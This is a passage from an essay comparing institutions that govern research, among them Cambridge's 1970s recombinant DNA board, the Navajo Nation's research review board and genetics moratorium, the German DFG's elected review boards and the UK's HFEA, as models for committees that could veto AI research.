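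The moratorium delayed MIT more than Harvard, although Harvard's plans had started the dispute. MIT already had P3 laboratory space, which stood idle, while Harvard's laboratory would not be ready until May or June 1977. Some research moved elsewhere, including important gene-cloning experiments that the Harvard chemist Walter Gilbert took to Porton Down, a biological warfare laboratory in Britain. A city can protect its own residents by sending a danger elsewhere, but the people who live there have no vote on the decision.

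Leber (2025), in *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape*, reports that nobody ever used Harvard's new laboratory, the subject of the original dispute, for P3 experiments. By the time it was finished, the NIH had relaxed its guidelines and Ptashne could work in an ordinary laboratory.

Cambridge later used its health powers against military research. In the 1980s the city prohibited the storage of toxic chemicals that Arthur D. Little, a consulting firm, was studying for the US Department of Defense. The firm sued and lost. The highest court in Massachusetts held that federal law did not override the stricter local rule, and that health authorities did not have to give reasons for adopting such a rule. The ruling gave the city a stronger veto than any university committee has, but less accountability than the review board, which had published its reasoning.

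The power covers dangers to the city's inhabitants. It would not clearly cover a targeting system written in Cambridge, because the people at risk would live in another country.

### From public check to industry standard

By spring 1979 the Biohazards Committee had lost so many members that its chair said there would be no properly constituted committee to enforce the rules. The council had accidentally repealed the 1977 ordinance in 1978, but nobody seems to have noticed until 1980, when Biogen, one of the first biotechnology companies, wrote to ask about opening a laboratory. The federal guidelines still bound Harvard and MIT, but not private companies.

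Biogen wanted the rules back and worked with the city on a new ordinance that covered large-scale manufacturing. It agreed to health monitoring, inspections and fees, but refused to accept an annual public review of its permit, which might force the closure of a plant that had cost millions of dollars. The council passed the revised ordinance 8–1 in April 1981, with Vellucci voting against it. The revised version replaced the annual review with an annual inspection.

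Scheffler uses Biogen's internal documents to argue that local rules helped the industry settle around Boston. One executive preferred Cambridge because it had already been through its dispute over the technology, while neighbouring cities had not. Another young company, the Genetics Institute, gave up a building it wanted in neighbouring Somerville because residents opposed it. It opened in Boston after another dispute over regulation and moved to Cambridge in 1982. Later, banks that lent money for laboratories asked the Biohazards Committee to confirm that a company had its approvals.

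According to Scheffler, ninety communities in Greater Boston had rules on recombinant DNA by 2024. Cambridge's committee still exists as the Cambridge Biosafety Committee, and 130 companies hold permits in the city, according to *Cambridge Day*. In *Local recombinant DNA ordinance*, Lipson and Chalfen (2000) counted just over 40 firms.

The evidence shows that strict rules did not keep the biotechnology industry out of Cambridge, but there is weaker evidence that they attracted it. Biogen's scientific advisers also insisted on being close to Harvard and MIT, and the universities would have drawn companies to Cambridge under almost any ordinance. California's industry grew quickly under looser rules. In a 1990 survey, two thirds of the companies still worried that local regulation would be an obstacle. Scheffler's narrower claim, that companies preferred a known rule to an unpredictable fight,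 has better support.

That preference gave industry a role in writing the rules. From the 1990s the Massachusetts Biotechnology Council, an industry group, offered towns a model ordinance based on Cambridge's. The ordinance replaced public hearings with approval and monitoring by boards of health. In 2009 the group began grading communities from bronze to platinum, and the surest way to earn platinum was to copy Cambridge. The safety rules remained, but residents lost much of their chance to argue about them. Public officials still issue the permits, so this falls short of industry capture, but the industry had become the main campaigner for a system that began as a check on scientists.

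### Was the board a model of democracy?

The Cambridge board has become a standard example of public participation in science. Leber thinks much of its reputation is myth. Krimsky, who took part in the controversy, wrote an influential history of it, and reviewers at the time accused him of bias. Historians have also relied heavily on a collection of interviews and film at MIT in which the Cambridge hearings have a central place.

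Leber draws on Rae Goodell, an early critic who had helped collect those interviews. Goodell pointed out in 1979 that Cambridge had used citizens' committees before, and that this one had less technical expertise than the others. The council also had less influence than it appeared to have. Mostly the same scientists repeated at City Hall the arguments they had already had at Harvard. The two universities ran a publicity campaign and got Nobel laureates to write to the mayor, while opponents had no institution behind them. Some biologists kept quiet about their doubts for fear that colleagues would dismiss them as cranks.

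These points weaken the claim that ordinary citizens took control of science. But the board did more than approve what Harvard wanted, since it added conditions that Harvard and NIH scientists had called unnecessary.

Park and Thacher, who belonged to Science for the People, admired the board but doubted that other cities could copy it. Sullivan had picked every member, so the result depended on his attitude. A manager who wanted the laboratory built could have chosen nine equally varied residents who trusted Harvard. Sullivan had promised unbiased citizens, but he chose Krimsky, who was close to Science for the People while it was campaigning against the research. The council could have limited Sullivan's discretion by confirming each appointment or drawing names by lot. Park and Thacher thought that even members chosen at random would tend to defer to experts unless some had experience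 of challenging them.

They also found the remit too narrow, because the board considered accidents but not who would profit from genetic engineering, what people would use it for or which alternatives society was neglecting. Two councillors told them that many residents distrusted the research and that some wanted a complete ban. The board was therefore more permissive than part of the public it represented.

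The narrow remit did have a democratic advantage, because it left broader questions about genetics to elected councillors rather than to the board's nine unelected members. The councillors could consider anything they liked when they received the board's report, so Cambridge met Friele's condition that a committee should help a parliament decide, not replace it. Voters could also remove the councillors at the next election.

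### Who comes to public meetings

Attendance at meetings on genetic research depended heavily on publicity. Hardly anyone responded to Harvard's small advertisement in February 1976, but four months later crowds overflowed City Hall. About 200 people came to discuss the Genetics Institute's plans in Somerville in 1981. When Biogen asked Cambridge for permission to expand in May 1982, no citizens came to oppose it, which the chair of the Biohazards Committee called "the biggest news".

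Even 200 people were less than 0.3% of Somerville's population, then above 70,000, yet the city refused to give the company a permit. Those people may have spoken for their neighbours, but nobody could tell from the meeting itself.

Political scientists have since measured how well such audiences represent a town. For *Who Participates in Local Government?* (2019), Einstein, Palmer and Glick read the minutes of planning and zoning meetings about new housing in 97 Massachusetts cities and towns, and matched the speakers with voter records. Speakers were older than other voters and more likely to be men, homeowners and long-time residents. About 63% of the comments opposed the proposed housing and about 15% supported it. Yet in a 2010 referendum, 58% of the state's voters chose to keep a law that makes affordable housing easier to build.

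Part of that gap may exist because some people support housing in general but don't want it next door. But most of the people who would live in the new homes didn't attend, often because they lived elsewhere or didn't yet know they would need one. Similarly, neighbours who fear a laboratory accident know where the laboratory is, but the patients whom a new drug might help can't know years in advance that they will need it. People who expect a loss are therefore likely to speak more at an open meeting than people who might gain.

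Sullivan's method avoided some of this because he sought out members instead of relying on whoever turned up. It also gave members time to question witnesses, which a speaker with a few minutes at a microphone does not have. The drawback was that one official decided which residents counted as representative.

The housing evidence may not fully apply to AI research. A building has neighbours, as Harvard's laboratory did, but a surveillance model can harm people thousands of miles from the university that trained it. If anyone came to a public meeting on campus, they would probably be researchers and committed campaigners.

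## The Navajo Nation's control over research on its people

A scientist who wants to study people on the Navajo Nation's land, which covers parts of Arizona, New Mexico and Utah, needs permission from the Nation's own board, even if a university IRB has already approved the study. The board therefore has a veto, whereas the residents chosen by one city official in Cambridge were there to advise on research that might harm them.

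### A board created by an elected council

The Navajo Nation Council, an elected legislature of 24 delegates, passed a research code in October 1995 and revised it in April 2002, according to a presentation by Begay. The code created the Navajo Nation Human Research Review Board. Becenti-Pigman, in *Message from Chair*, says the board was formed in March 1996 and exercises the Nation's "sovereign rights to regulate, monitor and control all research" within its borders. The board also serves as the institutional review board for the local area of the Indian Health Service, the federal agency that provides health care to Native Americans.

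Under the Code's 1995 text, the board reviews any research on human subjects within the Nation, and research elsewhere that concerns Navajo people as an identifiable group. Applicants must accept the Nation's civil jurisdiction. If they break the rules, the board can ask a Navajo court for an injunction and penalties of up to $5,000, on top of any damages. Even the Nation's own Diné College tells staff, on its *Institutional Review Board (IRB)* page, to submit research involving Navajo people to the national board as well.

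The board has 15 seats. In 1995 the Nation's president, two Council committees, a regional health board and the IHS area director each filled three. The Council has since combined the two committees' work in one committee, which now fills six seats. Elected officials therefore appoint nine of the 15 members, while the IHS area director, a federal official, appoints three. The Tohono O'odham Nation, in southern Arizona, appoints its entire research board. The chairperson nominates the five members, all enrolled in the Nation, and the Tohono O'odham Legislative Council appoints them for staggered three-year terms.

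At least two members of the Navajo board must be physicians, and at least one must represent the community. A meeting needs only five members, but they must include a physician and a community representative. An American university's IRB, by contrast, can meet without its only member from outside the university.

The Navajo Nation Council's *An Action Relating to the Health, Education, and Human Services Committee* (2025), a bill to appoint six members to the board, bars elected officials from these seats because the board "must remain free of political influences". The Council posted the candidates' names online and invited signed comments, including resolutions from chapters, the Nation's local units of government. Citizens could therefore object to a candidate before the committee voted, which is close to what Brown wanted for bioethics councils.

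Members serve three years. The 1995 text neither limits reappointment nor provides for early dismissal, so a president or committee unhappy with a member has to wait for the term to end. The end date can be unclear. The Navajo Nation Human Research Review Board lists Jonathan Hale's term as January 2024 to January 2027, but the April 2025 bill proposed appointing Hale for three years from the date of appointment.

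### Twelve phases

The Navajo Nation Human Research Review Board's *Procedural Guidelines for Principal Investigators* set out twelve phases, which start before the board sees an application and continue after the study ends:

1. The researcher meets the chapters, school boards or health boards where the study will take place and obtains resolutions supporting it.
2. A tribal programme agrees to be a partner and writes a letter of support.
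3. Staff check that the application is complete.
4. The researcher has ten minutes to present the study and then answers questions. The board deliberates in private and announces its decision.
5. If the board approves, the researcher waits a month for a permit, which lasts one year, and then collects data, reporting every quarter.
6. The researcher analyses the data and presents preliminary findings to the board.
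7. The partner programme's staff discuss the data and can add their own interpretation to the report.
8. The board approves a final report and a plan for sharing the results.
9. The researcher hands the data to a Navajo programme.
10. If the researcher wants to publish, the board votes on the manuscript.
11. The researcher presents the findings to the chapters and other bodies that supported the study.
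12. The data go to the Navajo Nation Data Resource Center.

In the first phase, local people have a say before the researcher has finished the application. Chapter residents can discuss and vote on a proposal at their own meeting, whereas the community members of a university board usually see it after scientists have settled the design. In the eleventh phase, the researcher returns to the same people with the results.

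Chapter meetings may attract an unrepresentative crowd, as public meetings in Massachusetts did. But a chapter is a permanent part of the Nation's government, so residents who missed the meeting know which body approved the study and can raise the matter there later.

### What the board has changed or refused

The board seems to send studies back much more readily than it rejects them. Its agenda for 18 November 2025 lists four new presentations and 21 returning ones (Navajo Nation Human Research Review Board, 2025). Under the guidelines, a presentation returns when the board has asked for more material or consulted an expert. The same study can return several times, so these figures do not show what share of applications the board questions.

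The board is busy. At one meeting, scheduled from nine to five, it had 42 quarterly reports to review and 25 presenters to hear, who would take more than four hours if they all used their ten minutes. With so little time per study, members probably rely heavily on what they read beforehand, as members of university IRBs do.

It is unclear how many studies the board has refused. The Code requires it to keep a file of the projects it approves and disapproves, so it could publish a count without naming anyone. The November agenda included approval of the minutes from June, so an applicant who wanted to learn from earlier decisions could wait months for the official record.

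A researcher whose proposal is refused can ask the board to reconsider within 30 days. The researcher must show that there is important new information, that circumstances have changed or that the board broke its own procedures. This is the fresh hearing that Gregg's idea of procedural legitimacy requires, but the same board holds it. The 1995 text provides no appeal to the president, the Council or an outside panel.

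### Delay and control of findings

The procedure is deliberately slow. Board members have two weeks to read an application before the meeting, and the permit takes another month, so even a study approved at its first meeting needs about six weeks. Seeking support from each chapter and waiting for the next board meeting add more time. A doctoral student with two years of funding might reasonably choose to study a different population.

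Some of this delay is useful. A chapter needs more than a day to give a researcher a considered answer, and the month for reading a manuscript is short compared with many journals' reviews. The month between oral approval and the permit is harder to defend, because the board has already made its decision. The board could speed up the paperwork without reducing anyone's control.

A more serious complaint is that the board controls publication. A manuscript needs five votes besides the chair's, so not replying has the same effect as voting no. Under the Code, the board can check whether a paper is accurate and readable, and also whether it is consistent with the Code's "goals, intent and policies". Hamburger's charge of censorship applies more directly to this board than to ordinary IRBs, which do not normally approve finished papers.

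The best reply is that individual consent cannot protect a group. Suppose a researcher interviews forty people about alcohol and publishes a paper describing their whole community as unusually prone to drinking. All forty may have agreed, but their neighbours, who did not, also bear the stigma. Researchers can also leave with the data and build a career on it while the community learns nothing. The data transfers and the return visit to chapters prevent that.

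The case for letting the board refuse papers is weaker when a finding embarrasses the Navajo government. If a study showed that a tribal health programme neglects its patients, the programme would discuss the data with the researcher before the final report, and the board that votes on the paper gets its staff from the Navajo Department of Health. Voters need such information to judge their leaders, so a power that protects the community from outsiders could also shield officials from accountability. The board could reduce this danger by giving written reasons for refusing a paper and limiting refusals to factual errors, breaches of confidence and specific harm to the group.

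### A temporary ban on genetic research

Elected officials, rather than the board, made the Nation's broadest refusal. In August 2001, a Council committee told the board to prohibit genetic studies until the Nation had a policy on them. A formal moratorium followed in 2002, according to the Navajo Nation Council's *An Action Relating to the Health, Education and Human Services and Naabik’íyáti’* (2024). It was to last until the Council amended the research code to cover genetics.

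*Why the Navajo Nation Banned Genetic Research* attributes the ban to a long-standing distrust of medical researchers and suspicion about how they would use DNA. It also cites the case of Carletta Tilousi, a member of the Havasupai Tribe in Arizona. Tilousi and others gave blood for what they thought was diabetes research, and scientists later used the samples to study schizophrenia and the tribe's ancestry. Tilousi discovered this in 2003, after the Navajo moratorium had begun, so the case helps explain why the Navajo Nation kept the moratorium but not why it started.

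By 2017 opinion had shifted toward allowing genetic research. After a workshop in Albuquerque, the Navajo Times' *Tribe may be ready to allow genetic research* reported broad agreement on allowing it among leaders, researchers, tribal members and even medicine men. The following February, a Council committee set up a working group to write a policy. The group held conferences and surveyed Navajo community members, then stopped meeting for over a year because of COVID-19.

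The 2024 bill proposed reviving the group with 14 voting members. It also contained a policy statement under which the Nation would own any intellectual property, products and other outcomes of genetic research with Navajo participants, and would decide when to share the data. Read literally, the statement would give the Nation ownership of an AI model that a company trained on Navajo genomes.

Three of the 14 seats were for community representatives and one was for a medicine person or spiritual adviser. The other ten members would choose these four. Under the bill, community representatives were to have extensive cultural or medical experience and knowledge of genetics, but a year later the Navajo Nation Council (2025) advertised the seats with "no expertise required". This opened the seats to many more people, although members still chose who would represent the community.

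All four seats were empty in February 2026, when the group met to review its drafts, according to the Navajo Nation Council's *Proposed Agenda of the Genetics Policy Development Working Group* (2026). A traditional healer had joined by May, according to the Council's *Approved Agenda* (2026). The people least familiar with genetics therefore joined after others had written much of the policy. Members' terms end soon after a new Council takes office, which should happen in January 2027, so the group may lose experienced members before it finishes.

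The Navajo moratorium continues until the Council acts, whereas Cambridge's would have expired unless councillors voted to renew it. The Navajo moratorium has stayed in place for years after the agreement that the *Navajo Times* described. This protects people from research under weak rules, but families with inherited diseases may miss research that could help them, and no delegate has to vote to extend the ban for another year.

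### Why this veto has democratic sanction

The Navajo board meets conditions that most of the committees in earlier sections do not. The Nation defines its people by keeping a roll of citizens. Those citizens elect a government, which has passed a law giving the board its power and stating its purposes. If citizens dislike how the board works, they can elect delegates who promise to amend the Code.

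The people the research might harm are largely the same people who hold this power. In a university, the researchers' employer appoints the committee, and the affected community gets few seats or none. Under the Navajo system, by contrast, visiting scientists have no vote, but they choose to apply, accept Navajo jurisdiction when they do, and can work elsewhere if the board refuses.

Elections give Navajo citizens imperfect control over research. Research rules are unlikely to decide many votes, and under the 1995 text no elected official can reverse an individual refusal. Citizens also sometimes disagree with their government. Becenti (2026), in *Navajo citizens confront leaders on data centers, mines, uranium*, reported that citizens challenged elected leaders over the future of the Nation's resources and asked for more of a say. Those citizens could, however, vote against the leaders they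 challenged.

The moratorium covers only research within the Nation, so a Navajo citizen living in Phoenix could presumably give DNA to a hospital there. That sample would reveal something about relatives in the Nation, who had no say in the donation.

### Tribal rules for AI

AI widens these gaps, because a developer may never visit the people whose data it uses. The 1995 Code defines human subjects as people with whom a researcher interacts or intervenes. A team that records patients in a Navajo clinic to build a diagnostic tool would probably need a permit, but a company that trains a speech model on Navajo-language videos from the internet probably would not. A Navajo court would also find it hard to punish a company with no presence on the Nation's land.

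The Nation began to write rules for AI in 2026. The Navajo Nation Council (2026) put a bill on a committee's agenda for 13 August to adopt an AI policy statement and create an AI policy working group. *Legislation 2026* (Navajo Nation Council, 2026) lists a November bill proposing a Council member for the group, so its membership was still incomplete. The genetics group has spent years on a similar task, and AI developers are unlikely to pause their work in the meantime.

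The Cherokee Nation, based in Oklahoma, adopted AI rules earlier. Anadisgoi's *Cherokee Nation signs first AI policy, vows to protect language, culture* describes rules for the Nation's departments, which may not use AI without quality review. Any AI application involving the Cherokee language needs the backing of fluent speakers. This gives a small veto to a group that is fairly easy to identify, although someone must still decide who counts as fluent and how many speakers have to agree. The Cherokee Nation's *Data Sovereignty and Governance Task Force* (2025) also published recommendations on AI, cybersecurity and data sovereignty, meaning a people's authority over data about itself.

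Gray, Satterfield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Avoiding the next digital divide* that tribal nations are unusually well placed to shape AI to strengthen their own governments, but they also warn about data privacy. Tribes can most easily enforce their rules when developers need something from them, such as access to a clinic, a contract or recordings that are not online.

### Who belongs to the public that decides

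The Navajo Nation could give its board a veto because it already knew who its citizens were. Many people whom AI research might harm belong to no such group. Political theorists use the term "boundary problem" for the difficulty of deciding who should take part in a democratic decision. A vote cannot solve it, because someone would first have to decide who could vote.

A popular answer is the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should be able to take part in making it as an equal. It explains why villagers under surveillance drones have a claim against a laboratory in another country, although they are not citizens of that country or the laboratory's employees or customers. Sahoo and colleagues' demand for community control appeals for the same reason.

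The principle is hard to apply, partly because who is affected depends on what the committee decides. Suppose a team wants to release a model that finds vehicles in aerial photographs. Refusal would affect the team and the rescue workers who might have used the model after floods, while approval might affect people in a future war that nobody can yet predict. To be safe, the committee would have to include everyone either decision could affect, which for a widely available model might be most of the world.

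Equal votes also seem unfair when some people have far more to lose, but giving those people extra votes can still leave them outvoted. Suppose a model seriously endangers 2,000 villagers and offers a slight convenience to five million customers. Even if each villager had a thousand votes and each customer had one, the villagers would lose by five million votes to two million.

A rival answer, the all-subjected principle, gives a say to the people who must obey a decision rather than to everyone it affects. This works fairly well for a state's laws but is awkward for a veto committee, because the people who must obey a refusal are the researchers. The villagers receive no orders from the committee, so on this principle they might have no claim to a seat. Other theorists would give a say to people who share enough trust and common life to govern themselves together. That describes the Navajo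 Nation well, but it excludes strangers in several countries who have only a surveillance system in common.

For people at serious risk, a veto makes more sense as a safeguard, like a research subject's right to refuse, than as a share of a worldwide vote. The 2,000 villagers could then object without having to outnumber the customers. The safeguard has to be narrow, because hardly any research would survive if every group that a model might slightly inconvenience could stop it.

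### Who may speak for a community

A group with a right to object needs someone to exercise it. In the Navajo Nation, chapters pass resolutions for their own areas, and a Council committee appoints a community representative to the board after reading letters of interest and support. In each case an elected or public body authorizes whoever speaks for the community, so people who disagree know which body is responsible.

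The Nation's control over research also depends partly on recognition by the US government. The government keeps a list of the tribes it recognises, and federal research rules leave tribal law in force. A community without that recognition may have respected leaders and regular elections but lack the legal power to make a visiting scientist apply for a permit. Navajo citizens are only a small part of the population represented by the government that decides which tribes to recognise.

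An AI committee at a university would have to choose among less satisfactory sources of representatives. In a war zone, the government that flies the drones may also appoint the village councils, which might seem the natural counterpart to chapters. Exiles can speak more freely, though they may have left years ago or support one side. International charities have staff and lawyers, but they usually answer to donors. Even a fair election among the people affected would need a list of voters, which would itself endanger people who fear surveillance.

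Where local institutions are reasonably free, researchers could copy the first Navajo phase by seeking those institutions' support before finishing the design. This would suit a system that monitors one city's streets or one company's workers. Elsewhere, a university could publish its reasons for recognising an organisation and let rival groups contest the choice, but the people most at risk may be unable to come forward safely.

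## German grant review boards elected by researchers

The grant review boards at the German Research Foundation (DFG) get their authority from researchers, the same people who apply for the grants, whereas the Navajo Nation's board gets its authority from citizens whom research might harm. The DFG, Germany's main research funder, spends public money but is a private association whose members are mostly universities.

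Researchers elect every member of 49 review boards at the German Research Foundation (DFG), which cover 214 subjects. Under Sahoo and colleagues' charter, researchers would elect three of the committee's eight members.

### Who can vote and stand

The next review board election is in autumn 2027. The DFG's *Election Regulations for the Election of the Members of the Review Boards* (2025) give the vote to professors and to anyone with a doctorate who does academic research at a recognised German institution. To be recognised, an institution that isn't a DFG member normally needs more than 100 such researchers, nonprofit or public funding, and a policy of letting staff publish freely. Doctoral students cannot vote, and an engineer at an AI company usually couldn't either.

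Each voter has six votes and can give up to three to one candidate. Voters can support candidates outside their own subject, so a historian can help choose who assesses machine learning.

Candidates need a good enough command of German and either a permanent research job or an independent research role. They cannot nominate themselves. Universities and other DFG members, approved learned societies and a donors' association nominate candidates, and the DFG's Senate decides the final list. Each subject needs at least two candidates per seat, and the Senate adds names if there are too few. If there are more than three per seat, those with the most nominations normally stay on the list, and a random draw decides ties at the cut-off.

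The Senate can also add candidates to balance the sexes. In the DFG's example, nominators have proposed six men and two women for a literature subject with four seats, and the Senate may then add up to two more women.

Members serve four-year terms and can be re-elected only once in their lifetime, whereas Sahoo and colleagues would let a member return after a break. Martin Vossiek, whose subject includes machine learning for information technology, joined a board in 2020 and began a second term in April 2024, according to EmpkinS's *2023 DFG Review Board Election* (2024). He therefore cannot stand in 2027.

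Voters cannot recall a member during a term. The DFG's Executive Committee can suspend a member for good cause, for up to the rest of the term, and must tell the member why. When a member leaves early, the candidate with the next most votes normally takes the seat, so officials don't choose the replacement. All terms end together, so researchers could in principle replace a whole board at one election. The staggered terms in Sahoo and colleagues' design would prevent this.

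### The 2023 election

In the latest election, 54,068 of about 150,000 eligible researchers voted, a turnout of about 36%. The DFG (2023) reported 1,631 candidates for 649 places. Women won 37.9% of the places, up from 32.1% in 2019. A display error affected one of the four ways to search for candidates, and the DFG extended voting by a few hours.

A large department could do a lot to help elect its own candidate, particularly in a small subject. If every voter had used all six votes, the average candidate would have received about 200. Seventy colleagues who each gave three votes to the same person would have supplied 210.

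### From application to refusal

When a computer science team applies to the DFG for money to improve how drones recognise people in aerial footage, the DFG's staff choose outside reviewers who know the field. The team never learns their names. The reviewers recommend for or against a grant, and the staff draft a recommendation based on the reviews.

The file then goes to the elected board. Under the DFG's *Framework Rules of Procedure for Review Boards* (2024), members check whether the staff chose suitable reviewers and avoided conflicts of interest. They also assess the proposal and decide how much priority it deserves. If the reviews are clearly positive or negative, one or two members usually handle the case in writing, and one member's opinion is enough. Doubtful cases go to a meeting, where the board tries to reach consensus and otherwise decides by a majority of the votes cast. Boards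 generally meet four times a year, according to the DFG's *The work of the review boards*.

The last step belongs to the Joint Committee or one of its subcommittees. The DFG's *Statutes of the German Research Foundation* (2025) divide the committee's 73 votes as follows:

| Group | Votes |
|---|---|
| Members of the Senate | 39 |
| Federal government | 16 |
| State governments | 16 |
| Donors' association | 2 |

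The DFG's member institutions elect 36 of the 39 senators, and the other three are the presidents of research organisations. If everyone votes, 37 votes are enough to pass a final decision. The senators can therefore pass any decision if they all vote together, while the elected federal and state governments together need five more votes.

Formally, a board only advises, and the rules require the committee to examine the board's work critically and vote separately. In practice, a negative opinion is probably close to a veto. Committee members cannot take part in the board's assessment or attend its meetings as guests, so they rely heavily on the file. The statutes also let DFG bodies circulate a batch of resolutions and treat them as adopted unless a member objects by a deadline. If the committee handles refusals this way, a board's negative opinion stands unless a member objects. The DFG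 doesn't appear to publish how often the committee departs from a board's advice, which would show how close a negative opinion comes to a veto.

The refusal would block only DFG funding. The drone team could look for another funder, or revise the proposal and apply again. It would receive the anonymized reviews and the board's reasons. The DFG offers no formal appeal because it considers a new application more constructive, and in a 2011 statement it cited a figure of 27% for how often researchers reapplied. The option to reapply comes close to the second chance that Gregg's account of legitimacy requires. Outsiders see much less, since proposals, reviews and the names of the members involved are confidential according to *Fachkollegien* (2024), the DFG's brochure for new board members.

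For critics of military AI, the larger problem is the boards' criteria. The brochure lists the quality of the project, the applicants' qualifications, the work plan, the working conditions and the budget. A board could refuse the drone project as poor computer science, but the criteria don't include who might later use the software to track people.

### Electing members to check the reviewers

Until 2004, the reviewers whom researchers elected wrote the DFG's grant reviews themselves. *Peer Review in der DFG* (Hornbostel and Olbrecht, 2007) describes how unelected reviewers took over much of this work. The DFG received fewer than 2,000 proposals a year in the early 1950s and about ten times as many by the 2000s, on increasingly specialised subjects. It came to rely more on these extra reviewers, whose role its statutes did not mention. By 1999 they were writing almost half of the reviews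 of individual grants.

The 2004 reform made this official. Staff now choose all the outside reviewers, and elected members check the process. Some critics said the reform took power from the elected members and gave staff a dangerous amount of influence, since whoever picks the reviewers can largely determine the result.

The boards may check the staff fairly lightly. Hornbostel and Olbrecht surveyed all 577 board members in 2006, and 79% replied. About 54% of those who answered the question gave low or very low priority to checking the choice of reviewers. More than 90% gave high priority to assessing the proposals and the reviews. Members may have trusted the staff, since 83% supported letting staff choose the reviewers as long as the board checked afterwards. The survey is twenty years old and covered only individual grants.

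Elected members have an even smaller role in large collaborative programmes. A panel of reviewers can carry out the board's assessment alongside its own, as long as at least one board member takes part. The DFG reported in 2011 that about two thirds of its money went through these programmes.

An elected veto committee at a university could face the same problem on a smaller scale. If the workload grew, members would rely on staff to decide which projects deserved attention, and the election would give authority to people who saw only part of the work.

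### The case for letting researchers choose

Researchers know the candidates' work and can judge who understands the field. They can also vote out a member who favours friends or ignores new methods, at least after a first term.

Election also protects the boards from outside pressure. Unlike the American appointees who review federal grants, board members cannot be dismissed by a minister who dislikes their judgement, or by a university president. The regulations also bar serving university leaders from the boards. Katja Becker, the DFG's president during the 2023 election, said the boards reflect the principle of self-governance in research more than any other DFG body.

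This argument has most force for questions of scientific quality, which few people outside a field can judge.

### The case against

In 2011 the literary scholar Roland Reuß and the lawyer Volker Rieble attacked the DFG in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*. They complained that nobody could stand for election freely and that the Senate decided the final list of candidates, which ensured that voters did not make a "wrong choice". The DFG replied in *Stellungnahme zum Beitrag „Die Freiheit der Wissenschaft ist bedroht“* (2011) that 267 learned societies and faculty associations had the right to nominate and 220 had used it. It also noted that Reuß's earlier attacks had concerned the refusal of a grant application.

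That reply shows that many groups could propose candidates, but the Senate still influenced who reached the ballot. Under the present regulations, if there are too many names, the number of nominations and a random draw decide who stands, which leaves the Senate less room to pick favourites. But the Senate can now add its own candidates, which it could not do in 2011.

Reuß and Rieble also argued that parliament loses control of the money once the DFG has it. The DFG replied that parliaments decide each year whether to provide the money, and that the ministers on the Joint Committee answer to them. Taxpayers therefore have a remote influence over the DFG as a whole, but no say in who sits on a board.

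The more serious difficulty for a veto committee is that the people it is supposed to check would elect it. Researchers have a reason to be strict with one another about money, because a grant for a weak project leaves less for everybody else, but they have less reason to be strict about harm to outsiders. Refusing the drone project would free some money for other applicants, but colleagues who do similar work might expect to be refused next and could vote against the members responsible.

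An older study suggests that insiders also shape what counts as good work. Hornbostel and Olbrecht report that Friedhelm Neidhardt examined 254 DFG proposals and 752 reviews in the 1980s. He concluded that the DFG relied to an extraordinary degree on the standards and interests of the disciplines, and suspected that this suited small advances better than scientific revolutions. The study predates the present boards, whose members were meant to apply more uniform standards, but researchers in the disciplines still elect those members.

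### Does election change decisions?

The best-known evidence comes from a very different kind of body, the American state commissions that regulate electricity prices. Voters elect the commissioners in some states, and politicians appoint them in others. *Elected Versus Appointed Regulators* (Besley and Coate, 2003) explains why the method might matter. Few people choose a governor based on electricity regulation, so the governor can appoint regulators who favor the power companies without losing many votes. When people vote for the regulator directly, regulation is the only prominent issue, so a candidate does best by siding with consumers.

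Besley and Coate compared electricity prices in 40 US states that did not change how they chose regulators between 1960 and 1997. They adjusted for the year, each state's costs, and economic and demographic differences. Besley (2002), in *Elected versus Appointed Regulators*, summarises an earlier version of the study. Households paid about $60 a year less, at 1992 prices, in states with elected regulators, and those states were also less likely to pass changes in costs on to customers.

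Cheaper electricity may have made supply less reliable. States with elected regulators had more power interruptions between 1984 and 1997, which is consistent with companies earning less and investing less in the network. Besley calls this evidence only suggestive.

None of the 40 states switched, so the study cannot show how prices changed when a state began electing its regulators. States that elect regulators may differ in other lasting ways, such as a stronger distrust of big companies. Besley acknowledges that researchers did not yet understand well why states choose one method over the other. Guerriero (2006), in *Dependent Controllers and Regulation Policies*, tried to account for that choice and seems to have found an effect for elected judges who handle regulatory cases, but not for elected regulators.

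Other studies are also mixed. A 1984 review of the early research concluded that how commissioners were chosen probably made little difference to the average customer. Later work found that states with elected commissioners had lower telephone charges, and that electricity companies there had lower credit ratings, a sign that regulators were holding down their profits. On balance, election probably moves decisions towards what voters want, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

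### Applying the evidence to research committees

If that conclusion holds for research committees, it suggests a risk in elections where only researchers vote. A price regulator is supposed to protect electricity customers from power companies. Researchers are in the position of the power companies, so the same incentive would lead a committee to favour the interests it should restrain. The effect might be weak, since the Stanford survey showed that researchers don't always want lenient rules.

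The evidence better supports elections among people whom the research might harm. A politician who appoints a committee has many other concerns, as a governor does, and may give in to universities or defence firms on an issue that few voters follow. A committee elected directly by the affected people would have less reason to give in.

Even then, voters would need a way to judge the members. A household sees its electricity bill every month, but someone living under surveillance may never learn which laboratory developed the software or which committee approved it. Under confidentiality rules like the DFG's, they also could not find out how the members had assessed it. The power cuts also suggest a risk that elected members will favour benefits voters notice now over preventing harm that comes years later. Researchers would notice a grant immediately, while the harm from a surveillance system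 may appear long after the members who approved it have left.

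## A British licensing authority with fixed terms and public meetings

In the United Kingdom, keeping a human embryo for research without a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) is a crime. A scientist who is refused a licence cannot legally do the work anywhere in the country, whereas one turned down by a German review board can look for another funder. A government minister appoints every member of the HFEA, while researchers elect the German boards.

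According to HFEA's *House of Lords debate* (2026), a briefing for members of the upper house of Parliament, the authority began in 1991 as the first regulator of its kind in the world. Most of its work is with fertility clinics, which also need its licences.

### What Parliament decided and what it delegated

In 1984 a committee of inquiry under the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed a licensing body for fertility treatment and embryo research. Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act in 1990 and amended it in 2008. The Act itself settles the most disputed questions:

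- Nobody may keep or use an embryo beyond 14 days, or after the first trace of the body's axis appears, if that comes sooner.
- Nobody may place a gene-edited embryo in a woman.
- Research must be necessary or desirable for one of the purposes in the law, such as treating infertility or serious disease.
- The research must need human embryos.

The authority decides whether each project meets the last two requirements, which the HFEA's *Embryo research in the UK* (2011) calls the intended purpose test and the necessity test.

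This division of labour answers much of Dahl's case against guardians, because elected legislators made the main ethical choices. But the authority still has a lot of discretion. One permitted purpose is to increase knowledge about how embryos develop, which almost any competent embryo study would do. The purpose test excludes little, so decisions depend mainly on what members think is necessary.

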